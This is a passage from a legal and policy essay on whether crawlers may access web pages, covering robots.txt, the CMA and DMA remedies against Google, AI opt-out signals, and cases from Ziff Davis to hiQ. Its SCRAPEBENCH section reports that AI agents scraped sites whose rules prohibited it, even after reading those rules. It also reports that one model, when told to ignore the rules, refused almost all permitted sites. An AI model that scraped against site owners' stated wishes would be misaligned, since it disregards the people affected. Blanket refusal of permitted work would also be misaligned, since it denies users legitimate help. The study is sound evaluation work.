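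A narrow right also avoids most of the objections to a general one. X warned the Commission about indiscriminate scraping and lost sales of API access, and named the face-recognition company Clearview. The Commission could answer that Clearview would never qualify, that researchers are few, and that X could still block everyone else. It could not have defended a right for all crawlers in this way. Legislators also seem to accept a narrow right more easily, since the EU has enacted one while the general American proposals have not become law.

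The main objection is that a right limited to approved people makes outsiders ask for permission, often from the company they want to investigate. X handled such requests badly, and it was not alone. Democracy Reporting International's *Access Granted* describes platforms' application of the article as inconsistent and often arbitrary, and says civil-society groups had particular difficulty during the 2024 European elections. The Commission's ruling on scraping should help, since researchers no longer need prior consent. But a researcher blocked by a platform still has to come forward and explain the project, which is a serious drawback for a journalist who needs to crawl anonymously.

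A narrow right can also distort what people choose to study. Keller imagines a linguist tracing a new slang word from Urban Dictionary and 4chan through Reddit and Instagram to news sites. Only the Instagram data might fall under Article 40(12), and only if the linguist could connect the project to a risk listed in the DSA. The linguist might find funding more easily by dropping the other sites, even though the study was meant to show how the word spread between them. Keller also suggests that Article 40(12) could help research outside the DSA, because courts that get used to protecting scraping under it may read contract law, data protection law and the EU's copyright exception for research organisations more generously.

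Much of the permission problem comes from who does the vetting, so lawmakers could reduce it without opening the right to everyone. National regulators already vet researchers for access to internal data and could certify them for public data too, though this would be slow for a study of an election a few weeks away. The Knight Institute's approach is faster because it requires no prior approval, and a project's purpose is disputed only if somebody objects. The new company could use neither route, because it wants the article for a commercial product.

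## Equal access for all crawlers

The new company in the example could also argue that the news site's policy harms competition. Neeva, an ad-free search engine, made this argument in 2022, when its cofounder Vivek Raghunathan and chief technology officer Asim Shankar called for "crawl neutrality" in Fast Company. They modelled the name on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should carry all traffic on equal terms.

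Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A company can't build an independent search engine without crawling most of the web.
2. Many websites admit Google's crawler and refuse those of smaller search engines.
3. The same sites can't afford to refuse Google, because they would drop out of the results that most people see.
4. Google therefore keeps the fullest index and the most users, and sites go on having little reason to admit anyone else.

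Raghunathan and Shankar conclude that the market won't correct this and that regulators should.

### How well the argument holds up

A search company that wants its own index has to crawl the web. It can instead buy results from Google or Microsoft, but it then depends on a competitor's prices and willingness to sell. Microsoft closed its public interface for buying Bing results in August 2025, and smaller customers had to find other suppliers.

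Sites refused Neeva's crawler in two ways. Some robots.txt files excluded every crawler except a few named ones. More often, the file allowed Neeva's crawler but the server returned errors instead of pages. Neeva's policy was to crawl any site whose robots.txt allowed Googlebot and did not exclude Neeva's crawler by name. On the news site in the example, it would have requested the article even though the robots.txt standard did not permit the request. Neeva disliked going further and hiding its crawler behind rotating network addresses, so it emailed and phoned site owners to ask for access. Its crawler reached hundreds of millions of pages a day, while Neeva put Google's total at 50 billion.

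That is one company's account of its own problems. Cloudflare (2026) has since published broader figures in a submission to Britain's competition regulator. It counted the distinct pages that each crawler reached on Cloudflare's network between 1 December 2025 and 31 January 2026.

| Crawler | Operator | Pages Googlebot reached for each page this crawler reached |
|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 1.7 |
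| GPTBot | OpenAI | 1.8 |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta | 3.0 |
| Bingbot | Microsoft | 3.3 |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 5.1 |
| Applebot | Apple | 14.9 |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 23.7 |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 167 |
| CCBot | Common Crawl | 714 |
| archive.org_bot | Internet Archive | 1,802 |

A crawler's page count depends on how much its operator wants to crawl and can pay for, as well as on how many sites block it, so this table doesn't directly measure how much sites favour Google. Sites rarely block Bingbot, yet it reached less than a third as many pages as Googlebot, and fewer than the crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic, which sites block far more often. Common Crawl and the Internet Archive are non-profits, and their very high ratios probably result more from small budgets than from sites blocking them.

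Figures on blocking are more direct evidence. Cloudflare found that, among customers using its tool for controlling AI crawlers between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many sites blocked other popular AI crawlers, such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot, as blocked Googlebot and Bingbot. Almost no site excludes Googlebot completely in robots.txt. These customers had chosen a product that blocks AI crawlers, so they aren't typical of the web. Cloudflare also sells that product, which would become more useful if Google had to run an AI crawler that customers could block without losing search traffic. Even so, the gap is large, and one would expect it from sites that depend on search traffic.

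The figures show that sites refuse AI companies. They are weaker evidence about small search engines, which were Neeva's concern. Sites readily admit Bing, which suggests that many will accept a second search crawler if they recognise its operator. An unknown crawler may be refused more often. Researchers found in 2007 that some robots.txt files, including those of US government sites, admitted Google, Yahoo and MSN while restricting other search engines.

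The dependence on Google is much better documented. Google has about 90% of the UK search market. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) analysed data from 13 news and press publishers and found that Google accounted for 37% of their online referrals, well ahead of any other outside source. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement*, a consultation paper from January 2026, concludes that publishers have "no realistic option" but to let Google crawl them. It also cites research Google published in 2019, in which showing less detail about publishers' pages in search results cut their traffic by 45%. A site that disappeared from the results would presumably lose more.

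The weakest part of the argument is the claim that unequal crawling keeps Google dominant. Bing can crawl nearly every site and still has a small share of the market, so access to pages can't be enough. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies Google's control over distribution as the underlying cause, especially the agreements that make it the default search engine. When Neeva closed its search engine in 2023, its own founders blamed the difficulty of getting people to try a new one, which fits that view. Rivals may still need equal access to pages, but granting it without changing anything else would probably not increase competition in search much.

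The argument is stronger for AI. Google's AI rivals already have plenty of users, and many of these companies have to negotiate for pages that Google collects through its search crawler. A publisher that can block an AI company's crawler can refuse access until it is paid, but it has no such leverage over Googlebot.

### Changing the sites or changing Google

A regulator who accepted the argument could require sites to admit rival crawlers, require Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, or require Google to share what it has collected.

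The equal-access duty that Neeva wanted would require sites to admit Google's rivals, so the new company would get the article. Crawler separation would instead reduce Google's advantage. The news site could admit Google for search and refuse it for AI, so Google would have to bargain for the AI use like everyone else, but the new company would still lack access. Sharing would require Google to hand over what it already holds, without any new visit to the news site. Raghunathan and Shankar offered this as a fallback in case site owners found it too much work to tell legitimate search crawlers from harmful bots.

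British and EU regulators have so far acted on Google rather than on the sites it crawls, partly because they lack the power to regulate those sites. The CMA can impose conduct requirements only on firms it has designated as having "strategic market status", which requires substantial and entrenched market power. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) binds only "gatekeepers", the largest platforms. Neither law would let a regulator order a newspaper to admit a crawler. American publishers have also focused on Google, with a draft bill that would penalise mixed-purpose crawlers.

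### Britain chooses opt-outs over a second crawler

The CMA designated Google in October 2025 and proposed its publisher requirement on 28 January 2026. Most publishers wanted to keep their pages out of AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google's search results, without weakening their ordinary search listings. None of the three main controls available at the time allowed this. "Noindex" removed a page from Google's results altogether. "Nosnippet" kept a page out of AI Overviews but also removed the descriptive text from its ordinary listing, which reduces clicks. "Google-Extended" covered the Gemini assistant and other products outside search, but did not cover AI Overviews.

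The CMA therefore proposed a control that would let a publisher stay in ordinary search results while withholding its pages from AI features. The final decision, published under the same title on 3 June, broadened the requirement. Publishers can now refuse both training and grounding, the CMA's term for live retrieval. The refusal must work for single pages and directories as well as whole sites.

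Training includes fine-tuning, which means adjusting an already trained model for a particular job. The January proposal had left out fine-tuning for AI features in search. Google had warned that if publishers refused this use, it could damage ranking, because Google used the same models to judge how relevant a page was. Cloudflare called that alarming, since a publisher who refused AI use might then do worse in ordinary search. The CMA thought Google could manage the risk, and Google later said it did not expect to need an additional control. According to the CMA, the legal notice also forbids Google from penalising publishers for opting out, "for example by downranking their Search Content".

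Google must also show publishers how users engage with their pages in AI features and take reasonable steps to attribute content accurately. But it doesn't have to remove pages from models it has already trained. It can't pay someone else to crawl a site that has opted out, but it can still use the site's text if that text appears in an open-source dataset.

Most of the requirement took effect in early December 2026, and Google has until March 2027 to provide the page-level control. The legal duty applies to AI output shown to users in the UK, but Stan (2026) reports in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that Google will introduce the controls worldwide.

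Many publishers had asked for crawler separation instead. The CMA accepted that separation would work about as well as opt-outs but rejected it because it would cost more. Google estimated its own cost at over £150 million a year. The CMA calculated that if separation increased Google's crawling by 30%, sites and their hosts would pay at least £25–50 million a year for data transfer alone. It based the 30% on how much OpenAI crawls compared with Googlebot.

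Cloudflare disputes the costs. It points out that Google already runs nearly twenty other crawlers, and that OpenAI and Anthropic use separate ones. A site that blocked the AI crawler might even see less traffic than before. The CMA answered that Google's other crawlers operate at a much smaller scale, though it acknowledged that Google had little confidence in its own estimates. Microsoft, whose Bingbot also serves multiple purposes, told the CMA that separation would be disproportionate.

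I̶f the two remedies really work equally well, however, even a modest difference in cost decides the matter.

The dispute is therefore about effectiveness. The publishers' best argument is that separation would let them enforce their own choice. The news site could block an AI crawler at its filter and check its own logs, whereas an opt-out leaves it relying on Google to honour it. The CMA reasonably replied that Googlebot would still copy every page for search, and no filter could stop Google from passing those copies to its AI teams. Someone would therefore have to inspect Google's internal systems under either remedy. Separation would still have given publishers independent records of AI crawling, but the CMA considered these unnecessary for its aim.

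Neither option would give the new company access to the article. The CMA hopes to make competition over publishers' content fairer by limiting Google. The Knight-Georgetown Institute complains in *KGI Comments on CMA Proposed Conduct Requirements for Google Search* (2026) that the wider package would do little to give search competitors data or let them offer Google's results. The CMA has since added a requirement that Google rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria (*Google search fair ranking conduct requirement*, 2026). In late October, it had still not decided on a further requirement about users' choice of search engine.

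The European Commission is examining similar conduct under ordinary competition law. In December 2025 it opened an investigation into whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers by using their content for AI without proper payment or a real chance to refuse. It is also asking whether Google gives itself privileged access to content, including YouTube videos, that rival AI developers can't use, which is close to Neeva's complaint. The CMA's June decision cites the investigation as one to watch, and the Commission does not appear to have announced a finding. If it finds an infringement, it could order Google to change its conduct, which could in principle include crawler separation.

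### Sharing what Google learns from searches

The EU has gone furthest in requiring data sharing. Article 6(11) of the DMA entitles rival search engines to anonymised data from Google on what people search for, which results they see and what they click, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. These data do not include the pages Google has crawled.

Google began offering a dataset of search queries in March 2024, but it attracted hardly any buyers. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) attributes this to the data's gaps and age. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months, and the data were on average four and a half months old when a buyer received them. The 30-user threshold removed 90–100% of unique queries, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.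 Small search engines most need data on rare searches, because they have too few users to learn about them on their own.

On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified that Google must supply much fresher data, for up to five years per recipient, and that chatbots with search functions can qualify to receive it. The price must reflect the extra cost of sharing plus a reasonable return, rather than the data's market value. The Commission did not find a breach or impose a fine.

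Google objects on privacy grounds. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, says in AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026) that unfamiliar companies would see Europeans' private searches without adequate anonymisation. The danger is real, since journalists identified individual AOL users from supposedly anonymous search logs in 2006 by reading each person's searches in sequence. To reduce it, the Commission requires Google to remove rare terms and direct identifiers, link no more than three queries together, and put each user in a group of at least 1,000 with the same location, device type and language. The Commission's April draft had set that minimum at 50. Recipients must also keep the data in a separate environment and pass independent audits.

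To qualify, a search company must have at least 50,000 average monthly users in the EU. It must also either have served the EU for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. A three-year-old company that entered the EU last year therefore cannot qualify, however much money it has. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* criticizes the rules for shutting out technically excellent newcomers with little capital. It also raises the concern that Google has a strong incentive to delay, because it earns almost nothing from sharing at cost.

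If the new company did qualify, it might learn from the data that many people click on the news site's article. That would help it decide what to crawl and how to rank the page. But it would still have to get the page from the news site, which would refuse. It also couldn't use the data to train a general-purpose AI model.

Google was due to finish the dataset in November 2026 and must settle its prices by January 2027, so rivals can expect access in early 2027 at the earliest. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) supported the draft as "a useful model for other jurisdictions".

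The American version came from Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some data on users' behaviour and some from its index with "qualified competitors", and to supply them with search results for a limited period. The index data are mainly a list of addresses, with facts such as when Google last crawled each one, so a competitor would still have to fetch the pages. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked for a pause on sharing, and the government appealed in February. After the Commission's July decision, Wolters Kluwer still described the American courts as working on such remedies.

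### Objections to making sites admit rivals

None of these measures opens a site to a new crawler, so supporters of crawl neutrality still have to justify imposing a duty on sites.

Equal access would raise costs for small sites. Google's crawlers account for about 4% of web traffic, according to Cloudflare data that the CMA cites. If ten more companies crawled on the same scale, they would add about 40% to today's traffic, and a site on a small hosting plan would pay for visits that might never bring it a reader. A legislature could exempt small sites and let the others limit each crawler's speed. It could also have companies share one crawl, which would reduce the load on servers. But Google would then be passing copies to companies that had made no agreement with the publishers. Publishers let Google make those copies in return for visibility in search, an exchange that the News Media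 Alliance (2025), a publishers' group, describes as a mutual understanding.

An equal-access rule also has to define which crawlers are comparable. Purpose and crawling speed are sensible criteria, but a site can't verify an operator's declared purpose. A regulator could follow the example of the EU's data-sharing rules, which use minimum user numbers, a record of operation and regular audits. Those tests are easier to apply than a general standard of comparability, but they favour established companies, while equal access is meant to help newcomers. A lighter test for crawling could require a verified identity, a declared purpose and a reasonable speed, since public articles are much less sensitive than logs of people's searches.

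A site may also have good reasons to prefer Google. Google sends visitors, while many AI crawlers send few, and some sites would rather charge those crawlers than admit them free. It is hard to object to this as discrimination. A new search engine has a stronger complaint, because it has no users to send yet. A narrow rule could give new search crawlers a trial period, then let sites refuse any that send no visitors. Sites could still refuse training crawlers, provided they could also refuse to let Google train on their content. A duty limited to search would therefore work better combined with the CMA's opt-outs or crawler separation.

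In the United States, site owners would probably challenge a duty to give all crawlers equal access under the Constitution. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land, and so owed compensation. A publisher could argue that forcing it to admit a crawler to its server is the same. A company seeking access would answer that the site already invites the public in, and that the Court treated businesses open to the public differently. Courts have not settled whether a request to a server counts as physical entry.

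The speech claim looks weaker. The news site would publish the same article, and the duty would affect only who receives it. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law that pressed universities to give military recruiters the same access as other employers, because it regulated what law schools did rather than what they said. Publishers could reply that an AI company may rewrite their journalism and present it to readers under its own name. That argument is stronger against AI crawlers than against a search engine that shows a link.

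## What robots.txt says and whether it binds anyone

The news site in the example records its preference for Google in robots.txt, a text file that anyone can open. Martijn Koster proposed the convention in 1994, when site owners mostly worried about badly written crawlers overloading their servers. Crawler operators followed it informally for 28 years before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it as RFC 9309 in September 2022.

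The standard sets out how a crawler should read robots.txt, but its rules are not a form of authorization. Its treatment of errors is consistent with this, as *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) explains. If a site returns a "forbidden" error for robots.txt, the crawler may proceed as if the file did not exist. The crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits only when the server itself is failing.

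### A sample file

This file for the news site admits Google's crawler, refuses two AI training crawlers by name and closes nearly everything to everyone else:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /
Allow: /about/
```

Every path on the site starts with a slash, so `Allow: /` lets Googlebot crawl the whole site. `Disallow: /drafts/` makes an exception for one folder, because when both rules match an address, the longer one applies.

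GPTBot and ClaudeBot, which collect training data for OpenAI and Anthropic, may not fetch anything. That includes the "about" pages that the general group at the end opens, because a crawler with its own group ignores the general one.

Google treats a robots.txt rule disallowing Google-Extended as a refusal to let it train its Gemini models on a site's pages or use them to ground answers in the Gemini app (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Google-Extended*). Googlebot still collects the pages, as Google-Extended is not a separate crawler (Rijo, 2026).

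The asterisk covers every crawler the file doesn't name, including the new company's. That crawler may fetch the "about" pages but not the article.

Robots.txt lets a publisher name crawlers but not purposes, so a publisher can't admit every search engine while refusing training. Google-Extended gets around this only because Google chose to look for that name. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Illyes* that Google said in an October 2026 video that the standard covers crawling, not how anyone uses the content afterwards. The format also has no field for a price, so a publisher willing to sell access can only write "disallow" and hope the crawler's operator gets in touch.

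The rules also depend on the name a crawler gives, which may be false. Even when the name is accurate, disallowing one crawler may not keep a page out of training data. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) consider a site that disallows GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a user asks for them. If the chatbot's developer trains on users' chats, a page fetched this way could still end up in the training data.

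### How many sites refuse, and who complies

The best-known count is *Consent in Crisis*, the 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, but its data end in April of that year. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fetched the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites in September 2025, and separately checked 3,668 news outlets. Mehri and colleagues randomly sampled 600 startups' websites in October 2026 and could determine the rules on 569 of them.

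| Sites | Share that refuse |
|---|---|
| Top million | 10.6% refuse GPTBot |
| Top thousand | 25.2% refuse GPTBot |
| News outlets | 34.2% refuse GPTBot |
| News outlets rated high for factual reporting | 55.4% refuse GPTBot |
| News outlets rated low for factual reporting | 3.7% refuse GPTBot |
| Startups | 3.2% refuse at least one AI training crawler |

By comparison, 4% of the top million refused Googlebot. Refusals seem to depend on what a site stands to lose. A startup's website is there to be found, whereas a newspaper's articles are its product. (Mehri and colleagues sell services that measure visibility in AI answers, though they chose their method before collecting the data.) Several newspapers, including *The Times*, *Le Monde* and *The Washington Post*, refused other AI crawlers but admitted those of OpenAI, which had licensed their content. The news site made a similar exception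 for Google.

A broader and newer count, reported in specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, found that 13% of 668,523 websites had rules for named AI crawlers in September 2026. That share apparently includes sites whose rules admit them.

The best-known AI crawlers mostly obeyed robots.txt in 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies from that year in which crawlers run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed the rules. In one of them, Kim and colleagues put controlled robots.txt files on their own servers and recorded which bots fetched and obeyed them. According to Mehri and colleagues, the same study found that compliance varied by type of crawler and fell as the rules became stricter. The experiment covered only bots that identified themselves, so it would have missed a scraper posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. Overall compliance is therefore probably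 worse than the results suggest.

Operators can also withdraw a promise to comply. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI did so for ChatGPT-User. A refusal also doesn't affect copies that a crawler has already taken. FineWeb-Edu is a training dataset of educational text drawn from Common Crawl's archive. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that over 20% of its text from before 2024 came from pages that Common Crawl had been refused access to by August 2025.

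### How AI agents judge the rules

The developers of a conventional crawler can decide once whether it will obey robots.txt. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can use tools such as a browser, may have to judge each site separately. *SCRAPEBENCH* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested how well six models make these judgments on 1,895 popular English-language websites.

They used a language model to label each site's rules and checked a sample of the labels by hand. Robots.txt prohibited scraping on 602 of the sites, but terms of service prohibited it on 1,525. On 1,024 sites, more than half the total, the terms contained a prohibition that robots.txt did not, so a crawler that reads only robots.txt would miss it. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked at samples from the fifty biggest sources in a large dataset of captioned images and found that about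 60% came from sites whose terms prohibited scraping.

Imperial and colleagues then asked each agent to scrape every site's landing page, using eight versions of the prompt. The table gives the share of prohibited sites that the agents did not scrape under four of those versions.

| Model | Plain request | Links to the rules | Text of the rules and a legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
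| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near 0% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Near 0% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.2 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near 0% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | Near 0% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |

Claude's 99.7% refusal rate doesn't reflect good judgement, because under the same prompt it also refused 98.5% of the sites that had no prohibition. The instruction to ignore the rules apparently led it to refuse almost every site.

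Reading the rules did little to stop agents from breaking them. Given links to the rules, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt on every prohibited site and the terms on 82.8% of them, then usually scraped the page anyway. When agents gave a reason for violating a prohibition, about 70% of the time they said robots.txt allowed scraping and disregarded the terms. The 180 people who took a comparable test were more cautious. Given a plain request, they declined to scrape 48.9% of the prohibited sites, but also 38.9% of the permitted ones.

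These scores measure respect for sites' stated wishes better than obedience to the law. A site counted as prohibiting scraping if its robots.txt refused a named AI crawler such as ClaudeBot. But ClaudeBot is Anthropic's training crawler, and collecting training data is different from opening one page for a user, as an agent does. A site's terms also may not bind a visitor who never clicked to accept them. The models tested are no longer the newest, and later ones may do better.

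### Stating a purpose instead of a name

The IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences nearly two years ago to develop a way for sites to state their preferences about how their content is used. The group has adopted two drafts. One defines categories of use, such as AI training, and the other specifies how a site attaches a preference to its pages. *AI Preference Attachment* (IETF, 2025) gives the example of adding the line `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` to robots.txt.

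Neither draft is a standard yet. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the group has nearly agreed on what "AI training" means and mostly settled on a provisional definition of "search". It is still arguing about a vaguer category covering live retrieval and other uses of a finished model.

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a separate proposal by Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic. Under Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a site writes `User-agent: __usage_ai-training` followed by `Disallow: /`, and every participating company reads this as a refusal of generative AI training. Anyone may submit such a draft, and this one has no formal standing at the IETF. Cooper thinks it may become the de facto standard anyway, because many existing crawlers can already read its format and because of who has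 promised to support it.

None of the four companies has said that it already honours the signal. According to Rijo's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (2026), Microsoft will start doing so on 1 February 2027 and Google plans to follow early that year, while OpenAI and Anthropic have given no date. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary.

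The new line isn't a request for crawlers to stay away, although it looks like a crawling rule. A general `Disallow: /` under `User-agent: *` doesn't count as refusing training in this scheme. Google will apply the new line only where a site has no separate rule for Google-Extended.

A signal like this could help the new company. The news site could replace its list of favoured and unfavoured crawlers with a policy that allows all crawling but forbids AI training, and a new search engine could then get the article. But the site would have to trust every crawler to obey the training ban, including those whose operators never promised to. Cooper complains that the four companies left out a matching signal for search, although Google and Microsoft together run almost the whole web search market.

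### Preference or veto

Many publishers want consequences for companies that ignore a refusal. A signal that companies can ignore without penalty restrains only those willing to comply. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, by the news industry standards body IPTC, recommends thirteen techniques for refusing data mining, including plain-language statements of rights and blocking at the firewall. This suggests that the IPTC doesn't expect any one signal to be enough.

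In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) raises the opposite fear, that the proposals would "effectively give website operators veto power" over journalism, archiving, accessibility tools and research on governments. EFF treats automated access to public information as a central benefit of an open internet, but accepts that sites may have good reason to worry about lost traffic and advertising. Participants in the working group have raised similar concerns. At a July 2025 meeting, one warned that a broad category for automated processing would shut out valuable non-commercial uses, according to the IETF's notes (*London 2025.07.17-18*, 2025).

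The working group has tried to stay out of the legal question. A chair told the same meeting that the group's job was to provide tools for stating preferences, not to make policy. The draft *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Paul Keller and Martin Thomson, 2025) states that preferences do not affect the applicable law, including exceptions to copyright.

Those terms give a site owner no veto, whatever the signal covers. EFF is worried about what would happen if a court or legislature later required everyone to obey it. Even then, Kelley's signal would do limited damage, because it covers only generative AI training and not archives or most research. The disputed category for using finished models is more dangerous. A tool that describes web pages to blind readers may well rely on a language model, and a site owner who meant only to refuse AI search summaries could refuse that tool too.

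### Ziff Davis v. OpenAI

Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable and other online publications, has asked an American court to give robots.txt legal force. It alleged that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, scraped its sites even though their robots.txt files disallowed it. It argued that OpenAI had therefore broken the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to copyrighted work. This was one of nine claims in the complaint, alongside several for copyright infringement, according to the court's *Opinion and Order* (2025).

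Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed the circumvention claim on 15 December 2025 on two grounds, either of which would have been enough. He wrote that robots.txt controls access to a page no more than a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass" controls access to a lawn, in a passage quoted in Goldman's *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* He also found that OpenAI had not circumvented the files, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

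Before that dismissal, Ziff Davis had asked to amend its complaint to add allegations about how OpenAI understood robots.txt, how the industry treats such files, and how OpenAI had changed GPTBot's handling of them. Stein (2025) refused in a separate December ruling, *Opinion & Order*. Industry custom was probably Ziff Davis's best argument, since reputable operators do act as if the file matters, but their compliance doesn't turn a request into a barrier.

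The decision looks right on the wording of the statute, because a visitor doesn't have to do anything about robots.txt before the page loads. Another court could disagree, and plaintiffs in several other cases have advanced the same theory, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim based on OpenAI's alleged circumvention* (2025). The ruling is also narrow. It doesn't cover passwords or bot filters, and it doesn't settle trespass or contract, where notice can matter even without a barrier. Somebody who walks past a "keep off the grass" sign, for example, may still be trespassing. Law360's *Ziff Davis, Inc. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* reports that OpenAI was still contesting a claim of contributory copyright infringement in June 2026.

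A site that writes no refusal hasn't necessarily consented to copying. Courts reached different conclusions in two of the earlier cases that Goldman lists as bearing on robots.txt. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a court in Nevada found that an author had given Google implied permission to keep cached copies, because the author knew how to refuse and chose not to. In *AP v. Meltwater* (2013), a court in New York rejected a news-monitoring company's argument that publishers licensed its copying by leaving their pages open to crawlers.

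### What a "disallow" line would count for under each right

A liability shield would make the line irrelevant to computer trespass. The news site could still cite the line in a contract case as evidence that the new company knew it was unwelcome, but that wouldn't prove the company had agreed to any terms.

Some terms of service require visitors to follow robots.txt, which turns a request into a contractual promise. A contract override would make that promise unenforceable for whatever collection the override protects. If it protected only collection that doesn't impair the site, a rule keeping crawlers away from a page that strains the server might remain enforceable.

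A duty to serve would conflict with the "disallow" line. The news site would have to answer the company's requests, but a crawler that follows RFC 9309 would read the line and never send any. The legislature would have to either make sites rewrite their robots.txt files or let qualifying crawlers ignore them. A sensible law would leave some rules in force, such as those that keep crawlers out of calendars that generate endless empty pages.

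Under an equal-access duty, the sample file would be the company's best evidence, since it admits Googlebot and disallows every crawler it doesn't name. The site would be safer with rules based on a crawler's purpose. It could probably keep refusing AI training if the refusal applied to everyone, including Google. A newspaper that refuses every AI crawler except OpenAI's could justify the exception only if the law accepted payment as a reason for different treatment.

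Whether robots.txt limits a legal permission to copy depends on how the law is worded. If the law allows copying of any work that a company has accessed lawfully, the news site will argue that ignoring robots.txt made the access unlawful. The company could use Stein's reasoning to reply that it got past no barrier, but that wouldn't settle the question. A legislature could also give the robots.txt line legal force, as the EU does by letting rightsholders opt out of its general mining exception in machine-readable form. Some European data-protection authorities also consider robots.txt when they judge whether scraping personal data was reasonable, and a permission under copyright law would not change that.

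## Terms of service and computer-trespass law

A "disallow" line has no legal force of its own, so the news site may also forbid scraping in its terms of service or have a lawyer write to the new company. If the company carries on, the site can claim trespass on its computers or breach of contract. American courts have made the trespass claim hard to win when anyone can read the pages. The contract claim has been more successful, and hiQ lost on that claim.

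### What counts as breaking in

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1984 to deal with hackers. It first covered only a few kinds of computer, such as those holding national-security or financial data, but now applies to practically every computer on the internet. It punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. Victims can also sue if they lost at least $5,000 within a year.

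The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't define "without authorization", so courts had to decide whether a site can withdraw authorization just by writing "no scraping" in its terms. If it can, every website owner can decide what is a federal crime on their site.

The Supreme Court first interpreted the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was supposed to use only for police work. Cooley's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* reports that the Court sided with him by six votes to three. Liability depends on whether a person can enter a system, or a particular part of it, which Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split over CFAA “Exceeds Authorized Access” Issue* (2021) describes as a "gates-up-or-down" approach. Because the sergeant had access to the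 database, his search didn't violate the Act, even though his reason for it was corrupt.

In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only a technical barrier can close the gate or whether a contract or policy can too, a question that matters a great deal for crawlers.

### hiQ v. LinkedIn

hiQ sold employers predictions about which of their staff competitors were likely to recruit, and it built them from public LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn's robots.txt refused bots in general but admitted Google's, much like the news site's file. In May 2017 LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter demanding that it stop, and said it had put technical measures in place to block it. hiQ sued.

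That August, Judge Edward Chen of the federal court in San Francisco ordered LinkedIn to withdraw the letter, remove the barriers between hiQ and public profiles, and put up no new ones. The order imposed a duty to serve one particular company, which courts very rarely do. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, upheld the order in 2019. The Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider after *Van Buren*, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the order again in April 2022.

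LinkedIn's main defence was that the CFAA forbade hiQ's scraping, so hiQ could have no right to do it. Judge Berzon (2022), in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation*, answered that the CFAA probably didn't forbid it. Some computers can be entered only with the owner's permission, but a public web page is open to everyone. If its owner refuses one visitor, people would ordinarily call that a ban rather than a lack of authorization. Berzon also relied on Congress's comparison of the offence with breaking and entering, and on the rule that courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

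On this reasoning, the new company probably wouldn't violate the CFAA by fetching the article, even after a letter from the news site. But the case was at a preliminary stage, so the court decided only that hiQ had raised "serious questions", and courts in other parts of the country don't have to follow the decision. Fetching pages behind a login is more likely to violate the CFAA. In 2024 a jury in Delaware found that Booking.com had violated it by getting another company to collect fares from a part of Ryanair's site that required an account. The judge overturned the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair hadn't proved $5,000 in losses.

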